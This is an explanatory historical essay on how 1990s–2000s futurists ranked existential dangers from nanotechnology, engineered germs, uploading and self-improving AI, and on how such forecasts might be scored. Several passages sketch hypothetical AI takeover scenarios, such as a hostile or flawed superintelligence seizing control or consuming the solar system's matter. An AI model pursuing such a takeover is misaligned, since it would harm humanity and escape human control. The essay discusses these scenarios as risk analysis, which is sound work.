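# How early futurists ranked technological dangers, and what happened

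## Who were the early futurists, and which technologies did they expect?

From the mid-1980s to the late 2000s, a small network of programmers, philosophers and engineers argued about technologies that mostly did not exist yet, and which of them might destroy humanity. Many were transhumanists, people who hold that humans can and should use technology to exceed their biological limits. They looked forward to very long lives, minds running on computers and machines smarter than any person. Some also thought the same inventions could kill everyone. They kept returning to four technologies: machines that build things atom by atom, engineered organisms, human minds copied into computers, and artificial intelligence that improves itself.

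### The people and where they met

In 1986, the American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, the first book-length account of molecular nanotechnology. This is the proposed use of programmable molecular machines to build objects atom by atom. Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that Drexler and his then wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute the same year to prepare the world for the technology and work towards its safe use. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, took part in much of what he describes.

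The Extropians were a looser and louder group. Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to Los Angeles and changed his name from O'Connor, started a magazine called *Extropy* with a fellow student who used the pen name Tom Morrow. They coined the word to mean the opposite of entropy. Their Extropy Institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list probably mattered more. The regulars he remembers from the mid-1990s include Robin Hanson, later an economics professor, and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, joined as a teenager. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, an introduction to a searchable copy of the archive, also lists Drexler, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the notable members.

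Two later organisations employed some of these people. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a self-improving AI. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Sandberg worked there for most of its existence. The institute closed on April 16, 2024, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

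When the journalist Jim McClellan visited the Extropians for the *Observer*, they had about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people checking the mailing list. In *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995) reported that the institute was barely scraping by and had its headquarters in an office upstairs in More's apartment. The list grew afterwards, and its archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. A survey of list members in early 2002, which the sociologist James Hughes cites, found that more than 80% were male and more than half were under 30.

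The same people appear repeatedly in the early futurists' books, magazines and conferences. Minsky wrote the foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and gave the keynote at the Extropians' second conference. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected machines to supersede people, reviewed the book for *Technology Review* in the year it came out, and eight years later he and Drexler both spoke at the first Extropian conference. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, credits two articles each to Moravec and to the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. In October 1997, while drawing up a short reading list for newcomers, Bostrom told the mailing list that *Engines of Creation* was "so damn brilliant" that he could not leave it out. When several of these people agreed about a danger, they had often read the same book or argued in the same thread, so their agreement is weaker evidence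 than agreement among strangers would be.

Most of them did not worry much about danger. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, wrote that the list occasionally discussed catastrophe, but that members generally dismissed it as easy to remedy or as acceptable given the rewards. Hughes criticised the group's libertarian politics and may have been unkind here, but his account fits the magazine's own advertising, which promised anti-ageing drugs, smart drugs and investment tips. The people who ranked dangers were a minority in an optimistic movement, and even they generally wanted the technologies to be developed.

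Most of what members said to each other in the list's first five years is unavailable. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser wrote that the public archive began in 1998, but a reader corrected him, noting that it also contains posts from 1996 and 1997. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) mentions in July 1996 that the list has just moved to a new server and that posts are now appearing on the archive.

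More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky were still debating AI in January 2026, when they met online with the artist Natasha Vita-More, a former president of the Extropy Institute. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Vita-More said they had all known each other for decades and added that they were "not aligned."

### A short chronology

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*; he and Peterson found the Foresight Institute |
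| 1988 | More and Morrow publish the first issue of *Extropy*; Moravec publishes *Mind Children*, on robots as humanity's successors |
| 1991 | The Extropians mailing list opens |
| 1992 | More and Morrow found the Extropy Institute; Drexler publishes *Nanosystems*, a technical defence of his ideas |
| 1993 | The novelist Vernor Vinge predicts superhuman intelligence within thirty years |
| 1994 | The first Extropian conference meets in Sunnyvale, California |
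| 1998 | Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association, a broader and less libertarian body |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute |
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes a ranked list of threats to humanity's survival |
| 2005 | The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford |
| 2006 | The Extropy Institute closes, calling its mission "essentially completed" |
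| 2008 | Researchers meet in Oxford for a conference on global catastrophic risks |

A couple of these dates are uncertain. Hughes dates the World Transhumanist Association to 1997. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, dates the mailing list to 1991, but two years later More told the list that it had begun "in 1991 or 1992". The date of the last entry is firm, because the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* website lists the conference as 17–20 July 2008. Attendees filled in an informal survey about the risks, and Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited a book of essays with the same title.

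### The four technologies

**Molecular nanotechnology.** The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* asks readers to imagine an automated factory, with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, made a million times smaller and working a million times faster. Its central machine is the assembler, a hypothetical device that could build a wide range of structures to atomic precision, including copies of itself. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule in place and push it against a chosen spot until a bond formed, a process proponents call mechanosynthesis. Ordinary chemistry instead mixes molecules in a liquid and lets them collide. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, quotes Drexler's warning that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

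Bostrom's example of what such machines could do is turning coal into diamonds, since both are carbon and differ only in how the atoms are arranged. The machines could also copy themselves, so one assembler would become two, then four, and after thirty doublings about a billion. Weapons production could grow in the same way, and Bostrom mentions the rapid creation of vast arsenals alongside the end of most disease. The nanotechnology that companies sell today, in coatings and fine powders, is a different thing. Bostrom remarked as early as 2005 that little of the billions then going into "nanotechnology" research fitted Drexler's vision.

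**Engineered organisms** are bacteria, viruses or larger living things whose genes someone has deliberately changed. A worrying example would be a virus altered to evade the existing vaccine. Of the four technologies, only genetic engineering was already in laboratory use in 1986, which may be why it excited the futurists least. When they wrote about biology, they usually wrote about extending life. But the Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* does include a question about the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology, machine intelligence and neurotechnology.

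**Uploading** means copying a particular brain into a computer that reproduces its workings. In Bostrom's description, researchers would first scan the brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into automated microscopes. They would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computer models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, they would run the whole thing on a powerful computer. If this worked, the result would be software with the original person's memories and personality. The Extropians saw at once that such software could be duplicated. One, who went by Jay Prime Positive, told McClellan that he imagined having several bodies and several copies of himself. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the upload would be conscious, or would be the same person.

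**Seed AI** is a program meant to improve its own design repeatedly until it becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans in nearly every field. A program that is good at programming would rewrite itself to be slightly better. The new version would be a better programmer, so it would find improvements that the old one missed, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in 1959 and later named it an "intelligence explosion". Futurists used "the Singularity" to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the rapid change they expected to follow. Bostrom reports that some transhumanists thought the Singularity likely, while others thought it more probable that AI would never bring any very sudden change.

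In the 2002 survey, members on average expected the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" to come in 2017. Only 21% expected no such event. Most of those who expected one thought it would come from computing or AI, medicine, or nanotechnology.

### Why they thought the four were linked

Hughes describes the Extropians' Singularity as a confluence of genetic, cybernetic and nano technologies, presumably because progress in one could speed up the others. If molecular nanotechnology came first, assemblers could turn sand into supercomputers powerful enough for both uploads and AI. Tiny robots could also take a brain apart and record its structure, which Bostrom names as one way to scan it for uploading. If AI came first, Good expected people to hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to the machines, which would include designing an assembler.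 If uploads came first, someone could make a thousand copies of one good engineer and put them to work on nanotechnology and AI.

Biology offered one route to artificial molecular machines, because cells already contain natural ones that people could learn to redesign. The first chapter of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* opens with a quotation that presents protein engineering as the first major step towards building with molecules in general. Nanotechnology and AI mattered less to the dangers of biology, because a dangerous virus needs neither an assembler nor a superintelligence.

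If the links hold, the order in which the technologies arrive matters a great deal. Moravec argued in *Mind Children* that intelligent machines threaten human existence but that humanity should build them anyway, because only a larger and more capable culture could survive the plagues and asteroids that would eventually come. The links also make the dangers hard to count separately. If a superintelligence designs an assembler and the assembler kills everyone, one person may call it an AI disaster and another a nanotechnology disaster, even if they agree on what happened.

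### What it means to rank dangers

The futurists were mainly concerned with existential risks, which would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A summary of Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, places nuclear war in a separate class of global catastrophic risks, which could kill enormous numbers of people but still leave survivors to rebuild.

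The definition refers to intelligent life from Earth and does not mention human beings, so a world in which robots replace us and flourish might not meet it. Moravec seems to have been untroubled by that prospect. Hughes quotes him as saying that people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket".

Calling one technology the "greatest" existential risk can mean, among other things, that it is the most likely to cause disaster, the most urgent, or the most worth working on. These can easily be three different technologies. Suppose someone in 1995 gives superintelligence a 10% chance of ending humanity within a century, nanotechnology 5% and engineered germs 3% (the figures are invented). She considers superintelligence the most likely cause of extinction. But if she expects dangerous germs within ten years and superintelligence only after sixty, the germs are more urgent. And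 if governments already spend heavily on disease control, nobody has any idea how to make a superintelligence safe, and hardly anyone has written about safe assemblers, a year of her own work may do the most good on nanotechnology. Extinction is about equally bad whatever causes it, so to choose what to work on, she should compare how much her effort would lower each probability, which she can't work out from the probabilities alone.

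In their own writings, the futurists often rely on the third sense while seeming to use the first. In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the implications of ultraintelligent machines "even if the chance" of having one soon was small, because the consequences would be so enormous. Bostrom argued similarly in 2005 that superintelligence, nanotechnology and uploading deserved serious attention even from someone who thought they were quite unlikely to arrive early. Neither argument depends on a high probability. The Future of Humanity Institute later adopted the third sense as a policy, choosing problems that were crucial, neglected and tractable, criteria that even an unlikely danger can meet.

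## How did they rank the dangers?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both became known for warning about AI, but around the year 2000 both ranked nanotechnology first. Only Bostrom tried to rank the dangers by probability. Yudkowsky's ranking is a few lines at the bottom of an email, and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who brought the subject to a mass readership in 2000, did not rank his three technologies. People attending the 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks were the first to put a number on each danger.

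### An outsider's estimate

The philosopher John Leslie taught in Canada and did not belong to the Extropian circle. In *The end is nigh*, published a month before his March 1996 book on human extinction, Leslie (1996) wrote that he had at first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, and had then raised it to 40%. He raised it because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised a dozen years before. Leslie estimated that roughly one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, people living today have a fairly ordinary place in its history, but if it lasts many more centuries, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived when we did, which would make us unusually early. Leslie took our position as evidence that humanity will die out soon.

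He did not say how strong he thought this evidence was. If he had simply compared one in ten with one in 10,000, the evidence would have favoured early extinction by a factor of 1,000, raising a 5% risk to about 98%. Raising it from 5% to 40% takes a factor of only about 13, so he must have discounted the argument heavily.

*Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), the engineer Ronald Bracewell's review of Leslie's book in Times Higher Education, quotes another figure from it, a chance of surviving five centuries that is "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bracewell complained that Leslie assessed the dangers one by one but declined to combine their probabilities, a standard actuarial calculation, and told readers only what he felt "inclined to say".

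Leslie thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away. For the near future, he worried more about full-sized computers. They already helped control nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might fail catastrophically. People working on AI often expected computers to overtake humans within a century, and Leslie reported that several of these people thought it might be good if computers then replaced everyone.

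### Nanotechnology as the killer, AI as the rescue

In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians' mailing list that he was in a hurry to build AI primarily to beat the nanotechnologists. He expected that if nuclear war did not come in 2000, grey goo would come a few years later. He thought trying to slow nanotechnology would only hand it to Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. These remarks survive in a reply by Billy Brown, another list member, who disagreed with them.

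At the start of 1999, a member, Bryan Moss, asked the list, mostly for fun, how the next few major technologies would turn out. Yudkowsky (1999), who was 19, answered in earnest in *Major Technologies*. He predicted upheaval from collaborative filtering, software that recommends things to people based on what similar people liked, and from "neurohacking", altering the brain to improve it. He called nanotechnology a wild card and said its first applications would be entirely destructive. At the bottom, he named a seed AI as "our best hope" and gave the "most probable kill" as "Grey goo; nuclear war provoked by a nanotech threat." He did not mention engineered germs.

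Both of those "kills" begin with nanotechnology. Later the same day Yudkowsky explained how it could lead to nuclear war. A country could develop nanotechnological weapons less visibly than nuclear ones. It would also have a better chance of disabling its enemy with a first strike, and more to gain from using the weapons. Fear of retaliation would therefore no longer restrain the nuclear powers, and one that saw a rival pulling ahead might attack while it still could.

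He also dismissed Drexler's proposed defence, an "active shield" of protective nanomachines that would work like an immune system. He conceded that such a shield might cope with malfunctioning assemblers, but thought replicators designed for war would beat it every time. By August he was putting this more plainly, writing in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* that he worried about deliberately developed weapons, not goo (Yudkowsky, 1999).

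In March 1999 he estimated that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less", according to a passage that den Otter, another member, quoted in a reply. In the same passage he put the likely date of a nanowar before that of a seed AI.

The 30% estimate covers every cause of death, including AI. Later writers have overlooked this. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the estimate as a "70%+ chance of human extinction from nanotechnology". The post then quotes the original passage, which contains no such claim.

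Yudkowsky's remarks that week allow a rough reconstruction of his estimates. He described our treatment by "Powers", the list's word for superintelligences, as "a fifty-fifty coinflip", in a passage Brown quoted on March 26. He added that this chance was about ten times larger than that of all other happy outcomes combined. If total survival is exactly 30%, about 27 points come from benevolent superintelligences and 3 from the other happy outcomes. The coinflip implies another 27 points for hostile superintelligences, which leaves about 43 for all the disasters that might happen first, including nanowar. These figures are much more exact than what he had in mind, and because he said "probably less" than 30%, the share for the earlier disasters could be larger. But by his own numbers, a substantial part of the danger came from the technology he was trying to build.

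Yudkowsky wanted to build AI anyway because of the order in which he expected events to happen. He wrote that when he imagined the future without his own intervention, he got "nanowar before AI before uploading". He was trying to speed up AI because it was the first desirable item in that sequence. He ranked the dangers largely by urgency, which was consistent with his belief that a superintelligence would be far more powerful than any nanomachine.

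### Objections on the list

Brown had told Yudkowsky in 1998 that he had never found grey goo plausible. He argued that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, and that human engineers would have to design them all. Until somebody removed that bottleneck, progress would come in "baby steps" and no group would get far ahead of the others. If he was right, few people would ever be able to destroy the world, because anyone who made dangerous replicators would face rivals with machines nearly as good.

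In January 1999 Brown turned the objection into a rival list of scenarios. Most of it depended on when automated engineering, meaning software that can design machines by itself, arrived relative to nanotechnology:

- If the software came much earlier, people could design advanced devices before they had an assembler to build them. The first assembler would then overturn society at once, and war would probably follow.
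- If the two developed together, almost every technology would improve very quickly, and superintelligences would appear within about a decade.
- If the software came late, nanotechnology would take decades to mature, and people would have time to get used to it.
- A seed AI might arrive before any of this and decide humanity's fate.

Brown put his money on the two developing together, with a "side bet" on the seed AI.

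Yudkowsky thought Brown had ranked two of the outcomes in the wrong order. If nanotechnology arrived all at once, its owner could take over the world "without much fuss". Primitive nanotechnology would be worse, because several countries would fight over it with half-finished weapons. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to start out primitive. Brown largely conceded, and now described a "danger zone" of speeds at which technology moves too fast for governments to adapt but too slowly for the leader to become unchallengeable. This claim was more careful than either man's original position because it made the danger depend on the pace of progress as well as on what the machines can do.

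In March, den Otter wrote that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology, which was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimated superintelligence. In July, den Otter argued that people could run from nanomachines, hide from them or even fight them successfully, and that a nanotechnology good enough to destroy the world would also be good enough to get some people off it. Den Otter thought none of this would work against a superhuman AI, and concluded that intelligence was "infinitely more dangerous than stupid nanites" and that creating a superintelligence in the hope that it would be kind was close to suicidal.

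Den Otter's alternative was that a rational person should do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become a superintelligence himself. Yudkowsky pointed out that if everyone reasoned this way, they would all sabotage one another. His better argument was that a superintelligence might be benevolent, whereas there was no chance of "the goo deciding not to eat you". By August he was saying that AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, because their victims would be equally dead, but that an AI could have a conscience.

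The two agreed about more than their tone suggests. Both thought a hostile superintelligence would be unbeatable. They disagreed about how likely a superintelligence was to be hostile, whether anyone could hold it back, and whether people could survive nanotechnology in the meantime.

Brown considered neither danger serious. He wrote in March that humanity had a very good chance of surviving even without an early seed AI, and he could not imagine a superintelligence caring about anything as "prosaic" as its supply of atoms. Hughes's account of the list suggests that many members agreed more with Brown than with either of the others.

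### Three technologies that copy themselves

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the argument to readers of *Wired* in April 2000. Joy was the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so it was hard to dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He had known for years that genetic engineering and nanotechnology were powerful, but he was surprised to hear someone he respected argue that intelligent robots were coming soon.

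Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He wrote that one robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building an atomic bomb had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy also thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even one person.

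He feared that somebody might use genetic engineering to create a "White Plague", the engineered disease in a Frank Herbert novel, whether by accident, in war or as terrorism. With nanotechnology, he feared that a simple laboratory accident might release grey goo. He also feared that intelligent robots, which he thought possible by 2030, might replace humanity as a superior species. He did not rank the three by probability or urgency, and he listed them in one order in the subtitle and another in the text.

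Joy also offered no probability of his own. He quoted Leslie's estimate that the risk of extinction was "at least 30 percent" but omitted that it covered five centuries, so a reader could easily take it for a near-term forecast. He added in a footnote that Leslie's estimate is substantially higher for anyone who accepts the doomsday argument. That is hard to reconcile with Leslie's own article, where the figure before applying the argument is 5%. Joy also quoted Kurzweil, a self-described optimist, as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

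Joy's proposal to give up some research altogether drew more criticism than his grouping did. But John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, also objected to his picture of the dangers. They agreed that self-replication posed a serious problem, but argued that threats seem larger than they are when a forecaster considers the technology without the society around it. On the Extropians list, one member wrote in spring 2001 that Joy was "right on the money" and that attempting AI was a monumentally bad idea while any real chance of catastrophe remained. Someone replied that people could not eliminate such risks entirely and that it was better to develop a friendly AI before nanotechnology than the other way round, and also asked Nick Bostrom whether his paper on "existential" risks was out yet.

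### Bostrom's order

On May 12, 2001, Bostrom told the list that he had a presentable version of a paper he had given at a Foresight gathering, and a journal published it the following year. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) divides the possible disasters into four classes. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches," humanity survives but never develops further. In "shrieks," it develops into something narrow and undesirable, and in "whimpers," a more advanced civilisation slowly loses what we value.

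Within each class he tried to put the likelier disasters first. His order for the bangs was:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. someone shuts down the computer simulation in which we are living
4. a badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered pathogen
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or grey goo
7. something unforeseen
8. a physics disaster, such as a particle accelerator experiment that destroys the planet
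9. naturally occurring disease
10. an asteroid or comet
11. runaway global warming

Bostrom called this a rough order and offered it as "a basis for further discussion" rather than as firm assertions. He gave no probabilities for the items, so the gap between first and fourth place could be large or trivial.

He put nanotechnological attack at the top because he thought a destructive replicator would be much easier to build than a defence against it. The technology would also be hard to regulate, since it needed no rare isotopes or large, conspicuous factories. Even if defences came in time, countries might still race to arm themselves and strike first, the danger Yudkowsky had described in 1999.

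Grey goo came five places lower because careful engineers could prevent it. They could avoid self-replication, keep the machines in sealed containers, or make them depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild. Bostrom had doubts about how much these precautions would help in practice. He observed that nuclear engineers could in principle have built only harmless reactors, yet armed forces had ended up with thousands of warheads ready to launch.

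Bostrom illustrated the danger of superintelligence with a machine that someone asks to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. For engineered disease he had a real case, in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. He still ranked engineered disease below superintelligence and the simulation. He knew that the simulation would strike some readers as frivolous, but answered that it would be "intellectually dishonest" to leave it out when no one had refuted the argument for it.

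Superintelligence is also more prominent in the paper than fourth place suggests. The shrieks include a flawed superintelligence that takes over without necessarily killing everyone, and a small group that uses the first superintelligence to impose its own values on the world. The shriek at the top of the list is a takeover by an uploaded mind that makes itself steadily smarter. Bostrom thought the shrieks had "substantial probability", but he did not compare them with the bangs, so the paper does not rank the four technologies overall.

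He wrote that it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure covers all four classes and has no end date. He called it a subjective opinion. It rested partly on indirect arguments, and he said he had no room to set out the details.

### Even odds for civilisation

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published a book on the same subject in 2003, which included the most quoted number of the period. *End of the world?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him as saying that the odds are "no better than fifty-fifty" that our present civilisation will survive the century. His estimate is about the end of civilisation, which billions of people could survive.

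The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* lists modified organisms, self-reproducing nanomachines and superintelligent robots among the threats Rees identifies, and calls the 50:50 figure largely a guess. Rees (2003) leaned towards biology in his own newspaper article, *A planet on the brink of oblivion*. He warned that engineered airborne viruses could wipe out populations, and that one embittered loner might be enough to cause a disaster. He thought we might never reach the point where one person's mistake could kill everyone. But he expected that long before then, millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks, and that society might decay under the repeated shocks.

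In 2006 Bostrom set Leslie's 30%, Rees's even odds and his own 25% side by side in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He wrote that such estimates inevitably involve a lot of subjective judgement. The three men were also estimating different things, since Leslie's figure was for extinction within 500 years, Rees's for the end of present civilisation within 100, and Bostrom's for any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects at any time.

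### The Oxford survey

For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at the Oxford conference in July 2008 the same questions about each kind of disaster. Participants gave their best guess at the chance that it would happen before 2100, at three levels of harm. The table gives the median answers.

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
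|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

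The ranking depended on the level of harm. Participants thought an engineered pandemic was more likely than nanotechnological weapons to kill a million people, and three times as likely as AI to do so. They considered AI and nanotechnological weapons equally likely to cause extinction, and an engineered pandemic much less likely. Estimates fell most for natural pandemics, from a 60% chance of killing a million people to a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing extinction.

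AI stands out because its median is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. The typical participant seems to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone. Dividing the extinction figure by the figure for a million deaths gives a crude measure of how likely each disaster would be to cause extinction once it had killed a million people. The result is a half for AI, a fifth for nanotechnological weapons, about one in fifteen for an engineered pandemic and less than one in a thousand for a natural one. The measure is crude because the two medians may come from different people, but the differences are still very large.

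Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, although some people may have left a box blank to mean zero. If so, the true medians were lower than the published ones, probably most of all for dangers that people found far-fetched. The categories also overlap, since nuclear wars are also wars. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about global catastrophes, so they were a poor sample of expert opinion, let alone of opinion in general.

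### The rankings side by side

| Year | Source | Nanotechnology | AI | Engineered pathogens | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Leslie | Grey goo two or three centuries off | Among the main near-term threats, with other computer dangers | A serious threat, unranked | 5%, or 40% after the doomsday argument: extinction within 500 years |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | Most probable killer | Best hope, with even odds of being hostile | Not mentioned | At least 70%: all causes, no end date |
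| 2000 | Joy | One of three, unranked | One of three, unranked | One of three, unranked | None of his own |
| 2002 | Bostrom | 1st as a weapon, 6th as an accident | 4th | 5th | At least 25%: any existential disaster, no end date |
| 2003 | Rees | Named, unranked | Named, unranked | Most prominent in his article | At least 50%: end of present civilisation by 2100 |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 5% as a weapon, 0.5% as an accident | 5% | 2% | 19%: extinction by 2100 |

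Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the Oxford participants all placed nanotechnological weapons first or joint first. They also agreed that someone was more likely to destroy the world with nanotechnology on purpose than by mistake, and the participants thought it ten times as likely. Joy was the exception, because he feared a laboratory accident. Bostrom and the participants thought natural pandemics were a much smaller threat to human survival than the things people might build.

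They had not reached these views independently. Joy had reread *Engines of Creation* before writing his essay. Bostrom tried out his list on an audience at Drexler's institute, and six years after publishing it, he helped write the survey.

The futurists disagreed most sharply about AI. In 1999 Yudkowsky saw it as the way to escape the other dangers, even if it had only an even chance of going well. Den Otter thought it was the worst danger, and Bostrom ranked it fourth among the causes of sudden extinction. Rankings of engineered disease varied almost as much. Yudkowsky left it off his list, while Rees, who had no stake in the Extropians' debates, put it at the front of his.

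They also disagreed about where to rank nuclear war, the only leading danger for which the weapons already existed. Brown told Yudkowsky that the arsenals of 1999 could at most set industry back to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades. Bostrom ranked nuclear war second because nobody could be sure it would leave survivors and because future arsenals might be larger. The Oxford participants gave it a 1% chance of ending humanity by 2100, compared with 5% for nanotechnological weapons.

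## How can such rankings be scored?

Participants in the 2008 Oxford conference gave nanotechnological weapons a 5% chance of killing everyone by 2100. No such weapon had killed anyone by December 2026, but that is weak evidence about whether the estimate was sensible, because a 5% chance of extinction leaves a 95% chance of survival, and four-fifths of the period remains.

Forecasts of extinction are also peculiar because people can score them only if humanity survives. If anyone compares the forecasts in 2100, the person who said 0% will score better than the person who said 5%, even if humanity survived by luck.

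### What eighteen quiet years prove

Suppose the danger is the same in every year from 2008 to 2100, and that surviving one year makes the next no safer. Write p for the chance of disaster over the whole 92 years. The chance of avoiding it for 92 years is 1 − p, so the chance of avoiding it for 18 years is (1 − p)^(18/92). The chance that it strikes by 2026 is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^(18/92)

For p = 5%, this comes to about 1%. The table applies the formula to four of the median answers Sandberg and Bostrom collected. The last column gives the remaining risk from 2026 to 2100 if nothing has happened so far.

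| Forecast | Chance by 2100 | Implied chance by 2026 | Remaining chance after 18 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological weapons kill everyone | 5% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Humanity dies out from any cause | 19% | 4.0% | 15.6% |
| Nanotechnological weapons kill at least 1 million | 25% | 5.5% | 20.7% |
| A natural pandemic kills at least 1 million | 60% | 16.4% | 52.1% |

Humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence for a calm forecaster over an alarmed one. On this model, someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% gave humanity a 99% chance of reaching 2026, and someone who put it at 50% gave an 87% chance. A reader who started with no preference between them should now favour the calmer one by about 53 to 47.

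An actual disaster is much more informative. Covid-19 has killed millions of people since the survey, so the pandemic forecast has already come true unless somebody engineered the virus. A forecast of 90% would have implied a 36% chance of such a pandemic by 2026, while a forecast of 20% would have implied a 4% chance. The same judge should now favour the higher forecast by more than eight to one.

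The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades testing experts' predictions. His 2023 paper with Karvetski and colleagues, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, uses the same arithmetic, which actuaries call compounding. In its example, a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. People who add the yearly chances instead get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. The Oxford participants gave figures for 2100 only, so nobody knows what yearly risk, if any, they had in mind.

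Compounding also assumes a steady risk, which makes it a poor model for a technology that nobody has invented. The risk is zero until the technology arrives, and then it jumps. Until then, how far a forecaster should lower her estimate depends on when she expected the technology to arrive, and a missed date can lower it more than survival does. Suppose a participant in 2008 gave molecular nanotechnology an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and a 1 in 16 chance of promptly killing everyone if it did, which makes 5% overall (the figures are invented). If she was sure it would not arrive before 2026, she should still say 5% in 2026. If she had put half of the 80% before 2026, its absence should bring her down to about 4.2%. If she had put 70 of the 80 points there, she should fall to about 2.1%.

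Survival may also owe something to luck. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. In 2022, he and his colleagues scored the 25-year forecasts against both what had happened and what might have happened instead. Assuming that Iran had acquired the bomb increased the specialists' advantage over generalists, while assuming that there had been a nuclear war eliminated it.

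### The claims inside a warning

Much of what the early futurists said can be marked long before 2100, because a warning about a technology contains several claims.

| Claim | An early example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is possible | Drexler: engineers could build an assembler | Somebody builds one, or shows that physics forbids it |
| It arrives by a date | Joy: intelligent robots may be possible by 2030 | The date passes |
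| It arrives before the others | Yudkowsky: nanowar, then AI, then uploading | One of them arrives |
| It works in the way described | Good: self-improving AI leads to an "intelligence explosion" | Engineers examine the working technology |
| It does the harm described | The Oxford participants: a 5% chance that nanotechnological weapons kill everyone | The harm happens, or people live with the technology for a long time without it |

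A forecaster can be right about what is possible and badly wrong about when. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil says in his talks that technology companies usually manage to build what they intended but tend to fail because their timing is wrong. Muehlhauser's impression from the old predictions he collected for *Futurism's Track Record* was that futurists are fairly good at judging what will be feasible but often expect it too soon, and that they show little ability to foresee the long-term social consequences. If he is right, the early futurists should have done best on the first claim in the table and worst on the last, which determines whether a technology is a danger.

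The order in which technologies arrive is easier to check than the dates, but predicting it correctly is less impressive. Yudkowsky's sequence has three technologies, which can arrive in only six orders, so a random guess has a one-in-six chance of being right.

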